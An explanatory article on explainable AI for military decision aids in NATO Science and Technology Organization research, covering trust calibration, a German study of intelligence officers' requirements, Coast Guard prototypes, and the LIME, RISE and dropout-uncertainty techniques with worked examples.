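# Explainable AI for Military Decision Support in the Research of NATO's Science and Technology Organization

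## Explanations, trust and how NATO's research organization works

Explainable AI for military decision support is applied research on how to show commanders, planners and analysts why a computer system gave its advice. Some of this research becomes public through NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), a network that defence laboratories in allied and partner countries use to share their work. Computer scientists supply the techniques for generating explanations. Psychologists and human-factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, try to find out what users do with the explanations.

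In a hypothetical example, an intelligence officer in a brigade headquarters has to judge whether an opposing force will cross a river at a bridge in the north or a ford in the south. The brigade has one reserve and can put it behind only one of the two sites. Software has processed drone images, radar tracks and patrol reports, and it shows the officer only "northern bridge, 84%". The officer cannot see what this figure is based on. Under the principles for military AI that NATO adopted in 2021, "clear human responsibility shall apply". If the commander moves the reserve north and the opposing force crosses in the south, the officer and the commander therefore answer for a judgement whose basis neither of them could inspect.

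A decision support system is software that gives a person information, assessments or recommendations but leaves the decision to that person. The model inside it is a black box if people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Deep neural networks are the usual example, because their numerical settings come from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Explainable AI (XAI) covers the methods that show people why an AI system produced a given output or how it works in general.

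"Explainability and traceability" is one of the six principles in NATO's 2021 AI strategy, which calls for military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent" (traceability means being able to check which sources and processing steps led to an output). Allies kept all six principles when NATO revised the strategy in July 2024, and a review board that first met in February 2023 is responsible for putting them into practice, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Review* (Granak, Reding and colleagues, 2022), the Chief Scientist's survey of STO work from 2010 to 2021, reports a similar recommendation that AI in human-machine systems be explainable. One group in that survey, which worked on the analysis of video, text and speech, linked explainability to accountability because decision-makers must be able to document why their system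 recommended a particular action. The 2021 principle covers verification and validation but does not require that explanations help users make better decisions.

### The Science and Technology Organization

The STO took its present form after NATO's 2010 Lisbon summit, through a merger of the Research and Technology Organization with the NATO Undersea Research Centre, according to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023). A board of senior national defence-science officials, chaired by NATO's Chief Scientist, governs it. The organization has its own maritime laboratory at La Spezia in Italy, but most of its portfolio is collaborative. Nations pay for their own scientists to take part, and a support office in Paris handles the administration. More than 5,000 scientists and engineers take part in about 460 activities, according to a job advertisement, the NATO Science and Technology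 Organization's *Vacancy notification Staff Officer Capability Coordination Group (Air) 2026* (2026).

Eight specialist committees, most of them called panels, run those activities. The eighth, which covers quantum technologies and other early-stage science, dates from 2024, according to the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *2024 Highlights*. Research on explaining machine advice tends to fall to older panels, especially Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) and Information Systems Technology (IST). These two panels' initials appear in the code of every activity they run.

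An activity starts with an idea that at least four nations support. The procedure in the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) then has the proposers write a formal proposal, which the panel must endorse unanimously at one of its two yearly business meetings. The board has two weeks to object to a full research proposal, and silence counts as approval. What follows depends on the type of activity:

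- An exploratory team spends about a year finding out whether a subject deserves more work. One such team, in 2018 and 2019, looked at meaningful human control, the condition that people understand and can influence an AI-based system well enough to answer for what it does.
- A research task group brings together experts from several nations for up to three years and usually ends with a technical report.
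- A symposium lasts three or four days and draws more than a hundred people, who present papers that the STO then publishes as proceedings. Specialists' meetings and workshops are shorter and also produce proceedings.

The IST-192 task group is an example of what a group can do in its three years. Its members worked on ANTICIPE, a prototype that extracts and processes critical information for commanders, and tested it in a NATO exercise based on Article 5, the alliance's collective-defence clause. The NATO Science and Technology Organization describes ANTICIPE as the first AI-based decision aid tested in such an exercise. The group used the exercise to study operators' trust, workload and situational awareness.

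A paper in NATO symposium proceedings may be the work of a single country. The four-nation rule applies to the symposium as a whole, not to each talk, so a team from one country's defence laboratory can present a study that it designed, ran and paid for alone, with its own officers as test subjects. Such a paper does not represent NATO's position. Even the Chief Scientist's review opens with a disclaimer that it does not represent the official opinion of NATO or of any government. A task-group report has the backing of several nations, but nothing in the procedure turns its findings into policy.

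Granak and colleagues warn that STO activities build on national efforts without an approved STO-wide vocabulary, so terms may vary from one activity to the next. A reader who compares two papers on "trust" has to check what each team asked its participants.

The open record is also incomplete. Granak and colleagues describe three levels of access. Anyone can download the open papers. Reports marked NATO Unclassified, which are not public despite the name, require a login that the STO gives to people from allied and partner nations. For the minority of reports marked NATO Restricted or higher, the website lists only the descriptive data, and readers must show a need to know. If the open literature contains no large trial of a technique, outsiders cannot tell whether nobody has run one or the report requires a login.

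### Four kinds of explanation

"Explanation" can refer to several quite different things that a screen might show. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) offers a useful way to sort them, drawn from commercial software design. The study interviewed 20 designers at IBM, most of whom worked on separate products, and focused on systems for analytics and decision support. To prepare the interviews, the researchers reviewed the technical literature and grouped existing methods by the form in which a user sees them and the question each form can answer. Other classifications group methods by type of model or stage of development, which matters to a data scientist but very little to an officer using the system.

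They arrived at four families. The first, the global explanation, answers the question of how the system works as a whole. Its simplest form lists how much weight each kind of input carries across all cases. For the river aid, bridging equipment might carry the most, followed by vehicle numbers and then water level. A more ambitious form is the surrogate model, a simple model that developers fit to imitate the complex one so that people can read the simple one instead. It might be a decision tree or a set of if-then rules, such as "if bridging vehicles stand within ten kilometres of a site and the approach road is paved, predict that site". But a surrogate can be wrong about individual cases. Liao and colleagues point out that a tree that approximates the model overall may not cover certain instances. The officer has no way of knowing whether tonight's case is one of them.

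Explaining one prediction is a narrower task, and the result is called a local explanation. The screen would show how much each input contributed to the 84%. For example, six bridging vehicles near the northern site raised the figure, and low water at the ford lowered it. With images, the same technique highlights the parts that most affected the prediction. Dozens of algorithms exist to answer the officer's question of why the model made this prediction.

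A counterfactual explanation shows how the output would change if the input were different. Without the six vehicles, the assessment in the river case would have been the southern ford. This answers "what if?" and "why not the ford?". In this case, unlike the other families of explanation, it also identifies the observation that the whole assessment depends on, so the officer knows where to send another drone flight if one is available.

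The last family uses examples. The system retrieves similar earlier cases that had the same outcome, such as three exercises in which similar vehicles appeared and the crossing came at the bridge. It can also retrieve a very similar case with the opposite outcome. Military people already reason from precedent often, so they need little introduction to this form, but the officer has to judge whether the similarities matter.

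Suppose that a patrol reported that morning that the six vehicles are wooden decoys, and that the report reached the officer but not the software. A bare "84%" gives the officer nothing to connect with the patrol's report. A local or counterfactual explanation shows the six vehicles as the decisive item, which makes the error easy to catch. The global list helps less, since it shows only that bridging equipment matters in general. Explanations could improve decisions mainly in this way, by exposing a reason that the user can check against knowledge the model lacks. This depends on the user having such knowledge and the time to apply it. An officer who knows nothing beyond what is already in the data will see a sensible-looking reason whether the assessment is right or wrong.

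Some of what the officer needs to know falls outside all four families. Liao and colleagues added questions about a system's training data, output and performance, which brought their list to nine types. "How often is it right in fog?" is a performance question, which no account of the model's reasoning will answer. Liao and colleagues also stress that an explanation's value depends on who receives it and what that person asked. A follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), turned this into a method in which designers first collect users' questions and then choose techniques to match. The team tried it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. Dutch researchers took up a separate question, how much explanation to give, in an experiment on choosing helicopter landing zones.

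### Trust, reliance and satisfaction

Whether explanations are judged to work depends on what one measures, and trust is easily confused with trust calibration. Trust is how willing the officer is to depend on the aid without checking everything. Trust calibration is how well that willingness matches the aid's reliability in the case at hand. An officer who knows that the aid is right 80% of the time, and who gives every assessment 80% confidence, is calibrated only on average, because the aid may be excellent on a clear day and poor when the opponent has put out decoys.

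Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This behaviour can differ from the user's attitude. For example, an officer with little faith in the aid may still accept its output at three in the morning with ten minutes to decide. Finally, user satisfaction is how clear, sufficient and useful people find the explanation, and they can be entirely satisfied with the explanation of a wrong answer. Researchers usually measure satisfaction with a questionnaire, which is inexpensive.

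An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose the river aid has made 100 assessments, 80 of them right. The officer responds correctly by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, since there are only two crossing sites and rejecting the wrong one means picking the right one.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct responses (of 100) | Gap between acceptance rates |
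|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 (75%) | 10 (50%) | 70 | 25 points |
| With explanations | 76 (95%) | 18 (90%) | 78 | 5 points |
| Accepting everything | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 80 | 0 points |

With explanations, the officer gives eight more correct responses, which a report on the trial could fairly call an improvement, but nearly stops catching errors. The officer accepts 16 more pieces of good advice and catches only two errors, down from ten. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, which shows how well the officer tells one from the other, shrinks from 25 percentage points to 5. An officer who accepted everything unread would do even better, with 80 correct responses, which suggests that the explanations have mostly made this officer more likely to agree. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it automation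 bias.

One might reply that 78 is still more than 70, and that a commander should take the eight extra correct calls. That holds only while the aid stays as good as it was in the trial. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the rate at which the officer accepts right advice and *b* the rate for wrong advice. The share of correct responses is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

With the rates in the table, this comes to 0.50 + 0.25*p* without explanations and 0.10 + 0.85*p* with them. The two are equal when *p* is two thirds, so explanations help when *p* is higher than that and hurt when it is lower. If the opponent's decoys cut the aid's accuracy to 50%, the officer without explanations gets 62.5% of the responses right and the officer with them 52.5%. This assumes that the acceptance rates stay the same as the aid gets worse. That is a strong assumption because a run of visible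 failures would presumably make anyone warier, though in war the failures may not be visible until late.

The count also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Explanations reduce the number of times the officer rejects right advice from 20 to 4, but increase the number of times the officer accepts wrong advice from 10 to 18. If accepting wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, explanations increase the total harm, even at the original 80% accuracy.

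If explanations helped the officer tell right assessments from wrong ones, the gap between the two acceptance rates would widen. For example, if the officer accepted 76 of the 80 right assessments and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones, 92 responses would be correct and the gap would be 75 percentage points. To detect such a change, researchers have to include wrong advice in the trial and record separately how often people accept it. If the aid is never wrong, they cannot detect the problem, because every rise in acceptance counts as a gain. Rising trust or overall acceptance is no substitute for this measurement. When Liao and colleagues looked at earlier experiments, they found that explanations improved people's understanding of AI systems, but the findings on trust and acceptance were mixed.

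## What German intelligence officers asked of a decision aid

Before testing explanations, researchers need some idea of what users want explained. Göhler, Bornschlegl and Tzschoppe investigated this among German army intelligence staff and presented their results at the STO's 2023 operations research conference. Their paper, *Factors Affecting the Willingness to Use Decision Support Systems in a Military Context* (2024), is about what would make an officer willing to use a decision aid at all. Explainability is one of eight conditions.

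### Five interviews about a system that did not exist

Between September and December 2022, the team interviewed five officers from G2, the intelligence branch of an army headquarters, which works out what the opponent is doing and is likely to do next. The officers came from three levels of command, serving in brigades, a division and a corps. They were analysts and staff officers who prepare assessments, and none were commanders. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewer had prepared questions but could follow up on the answers.

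The researchers used scenarios and an abstract decision support system instead of demonstrating a real product. This kept the discussion off the menus and bugs of one piece of software, but it also meant that the officers were describing what they would want from something they had never used, which people are not especially good at predicting. ChatGPT became public on 30 November 2022, so most of the interview period fell before officers could have had much experience with software that generates fluent but sometimes false explanations of its own output.

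Five interviews can reveal officers' concerns, but not how common those concerns are. If 30% of G2 officers share a concern, the chance that at least one of five randomly chosen officers has it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If only 10% share it, the chance is 41%. Interview samples are rarely random, so these figures are optimistic. Even so, a list of concerns from five interviews probably includes most of the common ones and misses many of the rarer ones.

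### The eight criteria

The criteria are resilience, speed, explainability, traceability, transparency, controllability, experience and usefulness. The earlier example of the river crossing aid, with its output "northern bridge, 84%", illustrates what each criterion would mean in practice.

Resilience and speed are separate requirements from understanding the machine. A resilient aid would keep working after the opponent jams the drone link or the headquarters loses part of its network. A fast one would deliver its assessment before the reserve has to leave. Both requirements can conflict with explanation, since an officer needs time to read reasons, and a full record of sources takes up bandwidth that a field headquarters may not have.

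Explainability, traceability and transparency are easy to confuse, and NATO's 2021 principles put the first two under one heading. An explainable river aid would show why it favoured the bridge, and a traceable one would let a user follow the 84% back to a particular drone image or patrol report. Transparency ordinarily means openness about the whole system, such as what data its developers trained it on and which kinds of sensor it ignores. Other STO teams may well use the word differently.

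Controllability would let the officer remove the six suspicious vehicles from the input and rerun the assessment, or overrule it. Of the eight requirements, this is probably the least specific to German officers. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The students strongly supported AI for demanding military tasks, provided that a human stays "on the loop", supervising the system and able to step in.

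Experience includes colleagues' experience with a system as well as the officer's own. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022) independently supports this, finding that trust in an AI system often depends on other people's dealings with it, both its developers and the users of its outputs. Finally, usefulness is whether the aid gives the officer worthwhile information. An aid that predicts a crossing at the only bridge for fifty kilometres may be correct every time and still not be useful.

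The list does not include accuracy as a separate item. Usefulness and experience presumably cover some of it, since nobody would call an aid useful if it were often wrong. But a system could be explainable, traceable and transparent and still be wrong a third of the time.

### Checking a warning and justifying it

The most useful idea in the German paper is its distinction between traceability, which an analyst needs to check a result, and explainability, which the analyst needs to justify that result to the commander.

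Suppose the brigade at the river also has a warning system. At 02:10 a drone camera picks up rocket launchers behind a wood, and the sighting goes into the brigade's system. The same footage goes to the division, whose staff include it in a summary with a new reference number. The summary comes back to the brigade, and the system counts it as another sighting. It then warns of an 80% chance of a rocket strike on the brigade's command post within 40 minutes.

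The system might reach 80% by starting with a 20% chance of a strike, or odds of 1 to 4, before any sightings. If launchers are four times as likely to be sighted when a strike is coming as when it is not, each independent sighting multiplies the odds by four. Two sightings would bring the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. But the second sighting was a duplicate of the first, and without it the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%.

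The analyst asks the system for a local explanation, which shows that two sightings of launchers within range contributed most to the warning. This explanation is faithful to the model, because the two sightings are why it arrived at 80%, but it doesn't help the analyst find the mistake. For that, the analyst needs traceability, the ability to open both entries, follow them back and see that they lead to the same footage with the same time stamp. Unlike the officer who knew about the decoy vehicles, the analyst has no outside knowledge to draw on and can catch the error only by going back to the source.

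Now suppose that the sightings had been independent and the analyst had confirmed it. The commander wants to know why launchers behind the wood threaten the command post rather than the artillery two kilometres away. Even a complete list of source numbers and processing steps would not explain this. The analyst needs coherent reasons, for example that the post is within range, that the launchers have a clear line to it, and that jamming of the brigade's radios began twenty minutes ago. If the system cannot supply them, the analyst has to work them out alone or tell the commander only that the system reached this conclusion.

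A system that explains its warnings well but makes them hard to trace to their sources is more worrying. It gives an analyst who has not checked a warning everything needed to argue for it. The commander then hears a plausible case from a trusted colleague, which is probably more persuasive than a percentage on a screen. The commander is also further from the footage than the analyst, and so less able to notice an error. Explanations at this stage could therefore help an analyst pass on an error that they would have caught if they could trace the warning.

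The distinction is based on what analysts think the commanders they brief need. The analysts may well be right, since they have faced commanders' questions. But a commander might care less about the machine's reasons than about its record on exercises, or about whether the particular analyst is usually right. A commander who has been misled before might want to see the footage in person. The Finnish surveys included officers outside the intelligence branch, but they covered whether AI is acceptable, not what a commander would ask about its output. Needs may also vary with the size of the headquarters, and another STO paper proposes different models for different levels of command.

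### When there is no time to check

Göhler and colleagues qualify all of this by noting that a sufficiently grave and urgent warning may force people to act on the system's output alone.

Time pressure is part of the reason. If the command post needs 30 minutes to move and the warning gives 40, the analyst has ten minutes to check and brief. The other reason would hold even with more time. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, *L* the loss if the strike hits an occupied command post, and *c* the loss from moving. Moving is worthwhile when *pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*. If losing the post is twenty times as bad as moving it for nothing, the commander should move at any probability above 5%. The probability was 80% in the faulty warning and 50% in the corrected one, so finding the duplicate would not have changed the decision.

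So acting on the system's warning can be a sensible choice rather than automation bias, when ignoring a real warning would be much worse than acting on a false one. Repeated moves cause trouble, though, because a command post that moves three times a night has little time to command, and an opponent who learns what triggers the warning can force the post to move at any time. The commander therefore needs to know the system's false alarm rate in advance. Explanation and traceability are useful the next morning, when the staff can find out why the warning came and whether to change the threshold.

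### Fifteen hypotheses that all point upwards

The team built a causal model from the interviews. In the model, the criteria affect trust in the system and acceptance of it, and trust and acceptance affect willingness to use it. The paper states these relationships as 15 hypotheses.

Models like this are common in management research, where they are called mediation models, and Göhler's other work includes several papers on what mediates knowledge sharing at work. The idea is that explainability leads an officer to use a system indirectly, by increasing trust. Researchers usually test such a chain with questionnaires and multiply the strengths of its links. With invented numbers, if one extra point of explainability on a five-point scale goes with 0.4 points more trust, and one extra point of trust goes with 0.5 points more willingness to use the system, then explainability adds 0.4 × 0.5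 = 0.2 points of willingness through trust. The same calculation gives the effect through acceptance.

All 15 hypotheses predict more trust or more acceptance. None of them predicts that trust will fall when the system is wrong. To see why this matters, take the two versions of the invented trial in the previous section and add up all the advice that the officer accepted:

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | All advice accepted (of 100) |
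|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Explanations make advice more welcome | 76 | 18 | 94 |
| Explanations expose errors | 76 | 4 | 80 |

Accepting a system is slightly different from accepting each piece of its advice, but the same problem arises. Both versions would confirm a hypothesis that explainability increases acceptance, the harmful one more strongly. The two are identical on right advice and differ only in the column for wrong advice, which no hypothesis in the German model addresses.

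A model in which trust depends only on a system's properties cannot represent an officer who trusts the system one night and doubts it the next. The warning system was just as explainable at 02:10, when it had counted one sighting twice, as on a night when it had counted correctly. If more traceability brings more trust, then less traceability brings less, and a bad system will lose its users, but this only accounts for differences between systems.

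This omission is partly excusable in a study based on five interviews. The study was about willingness to use an aid, which matters because an unused aid helps nobody. The officers were also discussing an imaginary system, so they could not report how they had reacted to its mistakes. The interviews did bring up checking a result by tracing it, which is how trust in a wrong result would fall, but the hypotheses do not include this.

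Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, starts instead from calibration, or getting trust to the right level. The article, listed by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, covers people and autonomous systems working together in military operations, across all the domains of a joint operation, such as land, sea and air. Mayer separates applications into data integration and analysis, autonomous systems, and decision support. The difficulty of calibrating trust, the consequences of getting it wrong and the possible remedies differ within each category.

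Mayer's categories are a helpful correction to a model that treats trust as a single quantity. The rocket warning belongs to two of them. For the analyst it is data integration, where misplaced trust means missing the duplicate, and a link to the footage is a remedy. For the commander it is decision support, where misplaced trust means an unnecessary move or a destroyed command post, and a link to the footage is not much use to someone with ten minutes to decide. A questionnaire that asked both of them "do you trust the system?" would average answers about two different problems.

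Göhler and colleagues planned a quantitative follow-up to test the hypotheses, but it does not seem to have appeared in the open literature. Göhler's publication list, on Helmut-Schmidt-Universität's *Dr. Georg-Friedrich Göhler* (2023), as updated in January 2026, contains no such study. The team may have run the test and kept the results inside the ministry, or a co-author may have published them elsewhere. The list does include a later paper, from 2024, in which Bornschlegl, Göhler and Wolff gave the Bundeswehr's planning office recommendations for developing, selecting and introducing military decision support systems. The prediction that explainability would have a positive effect has some outside support. Explanation features made Israeli military personnel less averse to algorithmic advice, according to an abstract that Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

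### What Coast Guard watchstanders chose

A project outside the STO took a different approach to users' needs by having users design the aid. *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center* (Haque, Lapadula et al., 2024) describes how a team from MIT Lincoln Laboratory worked with watchstanders at the Coast Guard's Sector Boston. Watchstanders are the people on duty who take distress calls and coordinate search and rescue. Like the G2 officers, they turn patchy reports into information that others act on.

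The researchers made several visits, interviewed the watchstanders and observed them at work. No real search and rescue case came in during the observation, so they watched a simulated one. In a session on the future of search and rescue, everyone wrote down at least ten ideas for AI or automation. The group sorted the ideas into topics, and each Coast Guard participant then cast one vote for the most interesting topic and one for the most valuable to the service. Some ideas were for full decision support, such as generating courses of action and recommending which boats or aircraft to launch, but automatic data entry won. Watchstanders type the same names, phone numbers and vessel details into several systems, and they wanted this work automated.

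The watchstanders' choice is a useful check on the German list. The G2 officers were given scenarios involving a decision aid and said what it would have to be like. The watchstanders could choose freely, and they chose help with paperwork over advice. The researchers had told them that ideas need not involve AI and had set out to follow their preference, so what the laboratory wanted to build does not explain the result. However, the result comes from only one command centre.

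The team also asked how anyone would verify that the machine had done each task correctly, and then had watchstanders draw storyboards for three uses: writing case narratives and timelines, suggesting questions during a call, and filling in vessel details and property outcomes. Each group drew its use twice, once with the AI performing well and once with it performing badly. The German hypotheses have no counterpart to the second drawing. Concerns from the storyboards, interviews and idea sessions included callers' privacy, safety in life-or-death cases, time lost correcting the machine's text, and liability if the machine failed.

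The resulting prototypes rely heavily on source-checking. One shows a call narrative with the text "35FT F/V NO OARS", meaning a 35-foot fishing vessel without oars, and highlights the parts of the transcript that produced it. Another underlines words that the speech recognition may have got wrong. In the example, it transcribed "no oars" as "no, ours", an error that could leave a search crew unaware that the vessel has no oars. This prototype also suggests answers that the watchstander can accept or correct, and notes whether each came from the call, the vessel database or the weather service.

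In the German terms, the highlighted transcript provides both traceability and explainability, because the passage each piece of text came from is also the reason for it. The rocket warning's conclusion appears in none of its sources, so the analyst needs an argument for it as well as a trail back to the sources. Highlighting works well for summaries and forms, but it will probably do less for forecasts.

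Watchstanders liked the prototypes. One praised being able to "go directly to the source in the transcript" and said of the suggested answers, "It gives me confidence that I can verify the options." The prototypes were screen mock-ups with no functioning model, based on the storyboards in which the AI worked well. Watchstanders who are confident they can verify an answer may still not do so. Haque and colleagues leave the effectiveness of the explanation features to later tests with working software, so their study does not show how many watchstanders would have caught "no, ours" with a caller on the line.

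The watchstanders suggested removing one feature, the transcript that runs during an incoming call, to reduce distraction and bias. The bias presumably arises because a person who reads "no, ours" while listening is more likely to hear those words.

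## Explaining a neural network's chess move as a stand-in for strategy

The German intelligence officers wanted reasons they could pass on to a commander. A year before those interviews, Govaers, of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, sketched how software might supply such reasons. Govaers presented the work in October 2021 at the STO's symposium on AI for hybrid military operations, which combine armed force with other means such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The paper explains a recommended chess move.

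### Why chess

Chess has some of the features that make strategy hard. Two sides want opposite things, every move changes what the other side can do, and the point of a good move may become clear only much later. Chess is also convenient to study because millions of recorded games are public, and anyone with a chess engine (a program that calculates and scores moves) can check whether a recommendation is good. No comparable archive of hybrid campaigns exists, and people still argue about which decisions in past campaigns were right.

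Both chess players see the whole board, take turns and know the rules, but in a hybrid operation a staff may need weeks to work out who was behind a cyberattack, or whether a power cut was an attack.

The officer at the river could catch the decoy vehicles because a patrol had reported information the software lacked. In chess, everything relevant is on the board and the network receives all of it, so a player can catch a bad recommendation only through skill at the game. Chess therefore leaves out the situation in which explanations looked most promising, where the user has information that the software does not have.

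### A bishop move and three threats

Govaers applied a 12-layer neural network trained on chess data to a single position after 60 moves. The network recommended moving a bishop from e2 to b5. The explanation listed the opponent's three most relevant attacking moves.

This format is easier to use than a list of numerical weights for 64 squares. A player can check each item by looking at the board, and a staff officer defending a plan would also begin with what the opponent could do next.

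The paper describes three techniques for examining such a network. LIME and RISE estimate which parts of an input mattered to an output. Uncertainty estimation helps users judge how far to rely on the output, but does not explain it.

### LIME: fitting a simple model around one case

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain a single prediction by any model, using only the model's inputs and outputs. For a chess position it would work like this:

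1. Describe the position as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the pieces on the board.
2. Make many variants by removing random parts, and run the model on each one.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original position.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted results. This is usually a sum with one coefficient per part, and those coefficients are the explanation.

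Formally, LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* = Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))².

Here *f* is the model being explained, *z* is a variant in the form *f* takes as input, and *z*′ is the same variant as a list of which parts are present or absent. The weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the variant's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω penalises complexity, and in practice Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of parts in the explanation, because people can't take in hundreds of coefficients.

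In an invented example, a network's threat score depends on two yes-or-no inputs: whether the opponent's queen bears on the king, and whether a knight supports the queen. Both are true in the actual position. With all four combinations weighted equally, the best linear fit starts at 0.275 and adds 0.35 for the queen and 0.25 for the knight.

| Queen | Knight | Model's score | Linear fit | Model minus fit |
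|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.9 | 0.875 | +0.025 |
| Present | Absent | 0.6 | 0.625 | −0.025 |
| Absent | Present | 0.5 | 0.525 | −0.025 |
| Absent | Absent | 0.3 | 0.275 | +0.025 |

The linear fit is off by only 0.025 everywhere, but it doesn't show that the queen and knight work together. The queen adds 0.4 to the score when the knight is present and 0.3 when it is absent. A linear model gives the queen a single weight, here 0.35, which is wrong in both cases.

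That hardly matters here, but it matters more if the threat needs both pieces. Suppose the score is 0.9 with both the queen and the knight and 0.1 otherwise. The fit then assigns 0.4 to each piece and misses by 0.2 at every point. A commander reading it would conclude that eliminating one piece removes half of the danger and that both have to go, when eliminating either one removes all of it. In a real headquarters, that mistake could mean planning two strikes when one would be enough.

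The result also depends on settings that the user never sees. In the first example, if the weights are 1 for the actual position, 0.5 for each variant with one piece missing and 0.25 for the variant with both missing, the effects become about 0.37 and 0.27. As the weighting narrows further around the actual position, the effects approach 0.4 and 0.3.

Sampling causes a bigger problem. With 20 pieces there are about a million possible variants, and LIME typically samples a few thousand. If a run of the two-piece example misses the variant with only the knight, the other three scores give the queen and the knight 0.3 each. If it misses the variant with only the queen instead, the queen gets 0.4 and the knight 0.2. The same model and position can therefore produce one explanation in which the two pieces are equally important and another in which the queen is twice as important as the knight.

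Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged the first of these problems, warning that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case at hand, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the fit's error and showing it to the user. In the invented examples, the error of 0.025 or 0.2 would appear next to the coefficients, which seems the least a decision aid should do. They were more optimistic about sampling because they expected the weights to make the method fairly robust to noise.

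### RISE: averaging random masks

RISE, or Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, does without the simple model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, designed it for images. It hides random parts of a picture, records the model's confidence each time, and gives each pixel the average confidence over the versions in which that pixel stayed visible. With *N* random masks *M*ᵢ, the importance of pixel λ in image *I* is approximately

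*S*(λ) ≈ 1 / (E[*M*] · *N*) × Σ *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) · *M*ᵢ(λ).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the image by the mask, pixel by pixel, and E[*M*] is the average share of the image that a mask leaves visible. The formula therefore weights each mask by how confident the model remains when given only the masked image.

In the example with the queen and the knight, masks that keep each piece half of the time would give the queen (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75 and the knight (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70. A pawn with no effect would get 0.575, the average of all four scores. The numbers are therefore useful only in comparison with one another. An officer who took 0.575 to mean that the pawn accounts for more than half of the threat would be badly misled.

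An example from Petsiuk and colleagues shows the method at its best. An image classifier had reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The importance map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, so a viewer could see both the mistake and its probable cause.

The method has to be adapted before it can be used on a chessboard instead of photographs. Petsiuk and colleagues generate small coarse masks, enlarge them smoothly and shift them at random, because hiding single pixels independently can cause erratic changes in the output. This leaves some areas partly dimmed. A partly dimmed photograph is still usable, but a chess piece is either on the board or not, so a version for chess has to remove pieces altogether.

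RISE also needs many masks, usually thousands according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which takes a lot of computing. With too few, the map depends partly on which masks happened to be drawn. The same review recommends comparing the map with the results of other methods. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a large weather-forecasting model, where RISE and a second method highlighted similar regions as the basis of a humidity forecast for Zurich.

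### Estimating uncertainty

The third technique makes a network output an estimate of its uncertainty. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) separates two sources of uncertainty. One is noise in the data, which more training examples would not remove. In chess, this might come from a type of position that equally good players sometimes win and sometimes lose. The other is uncertainty in the model itself, which is greatest for positions unlike those in its training data.

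For the noise, the network learns to predict a variance σ² along with its answer. For predictions of a number, training minimises

(1/*N*) Σ [ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))² / 2σ(*x*ᵢ)² + ½ log σ(*x*ᵢ)² ].

The first term reduces the penalty for an error when the network predicts a large variance, and the second term increases with the predicted variance. If the network's prediction is off by 2, the total penalty is 2 with a predicted variance of 1, about 1.19 with a variance of 4 and about 1.51 with a variance of 16. The penalty is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the network learns how large its errors tend to be without anyone labelling the uncertain cases.

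For the network's ignorance, the technique uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. It is common in training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave a theoretical argument for also using it to estimate uncertainty, and in Kendall and Gal's version the network stays in this state when it makes predictions. The same position goes through the network *T* times, and the total uncertainty is

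Var(*y*) ≈ (1/*T*) Σ *ŷ*ₜ² − ((1/*T*) Σ *ŷ*ₜ)² + (1/*T*) Σ σ̂ₜ².

The first two terms measure how much the runs' predictions differ, and the last is the average variance they predict. If four runs put the chance of winning at 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7, the variance between them is 0.01. Adding an average predicted variance of 0.03 gives a total of 0.04, so the screen would show 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

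The uncertainty estimate from Monte Carlo dropout could be useful to a commander if it rose when the opponent did something new. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested whether the estimate rises on unfamiliar inputs, using simple artificial problems. They trained networks on points along a curve with a gap in the middle, and compared dropout with two established Bayesian methods. The uncertainty of both Bayesian methods grew inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while that of dropout stayed roughly constant. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors in the region where it had no training data, but its uncertainty was the same there as elsewhere.

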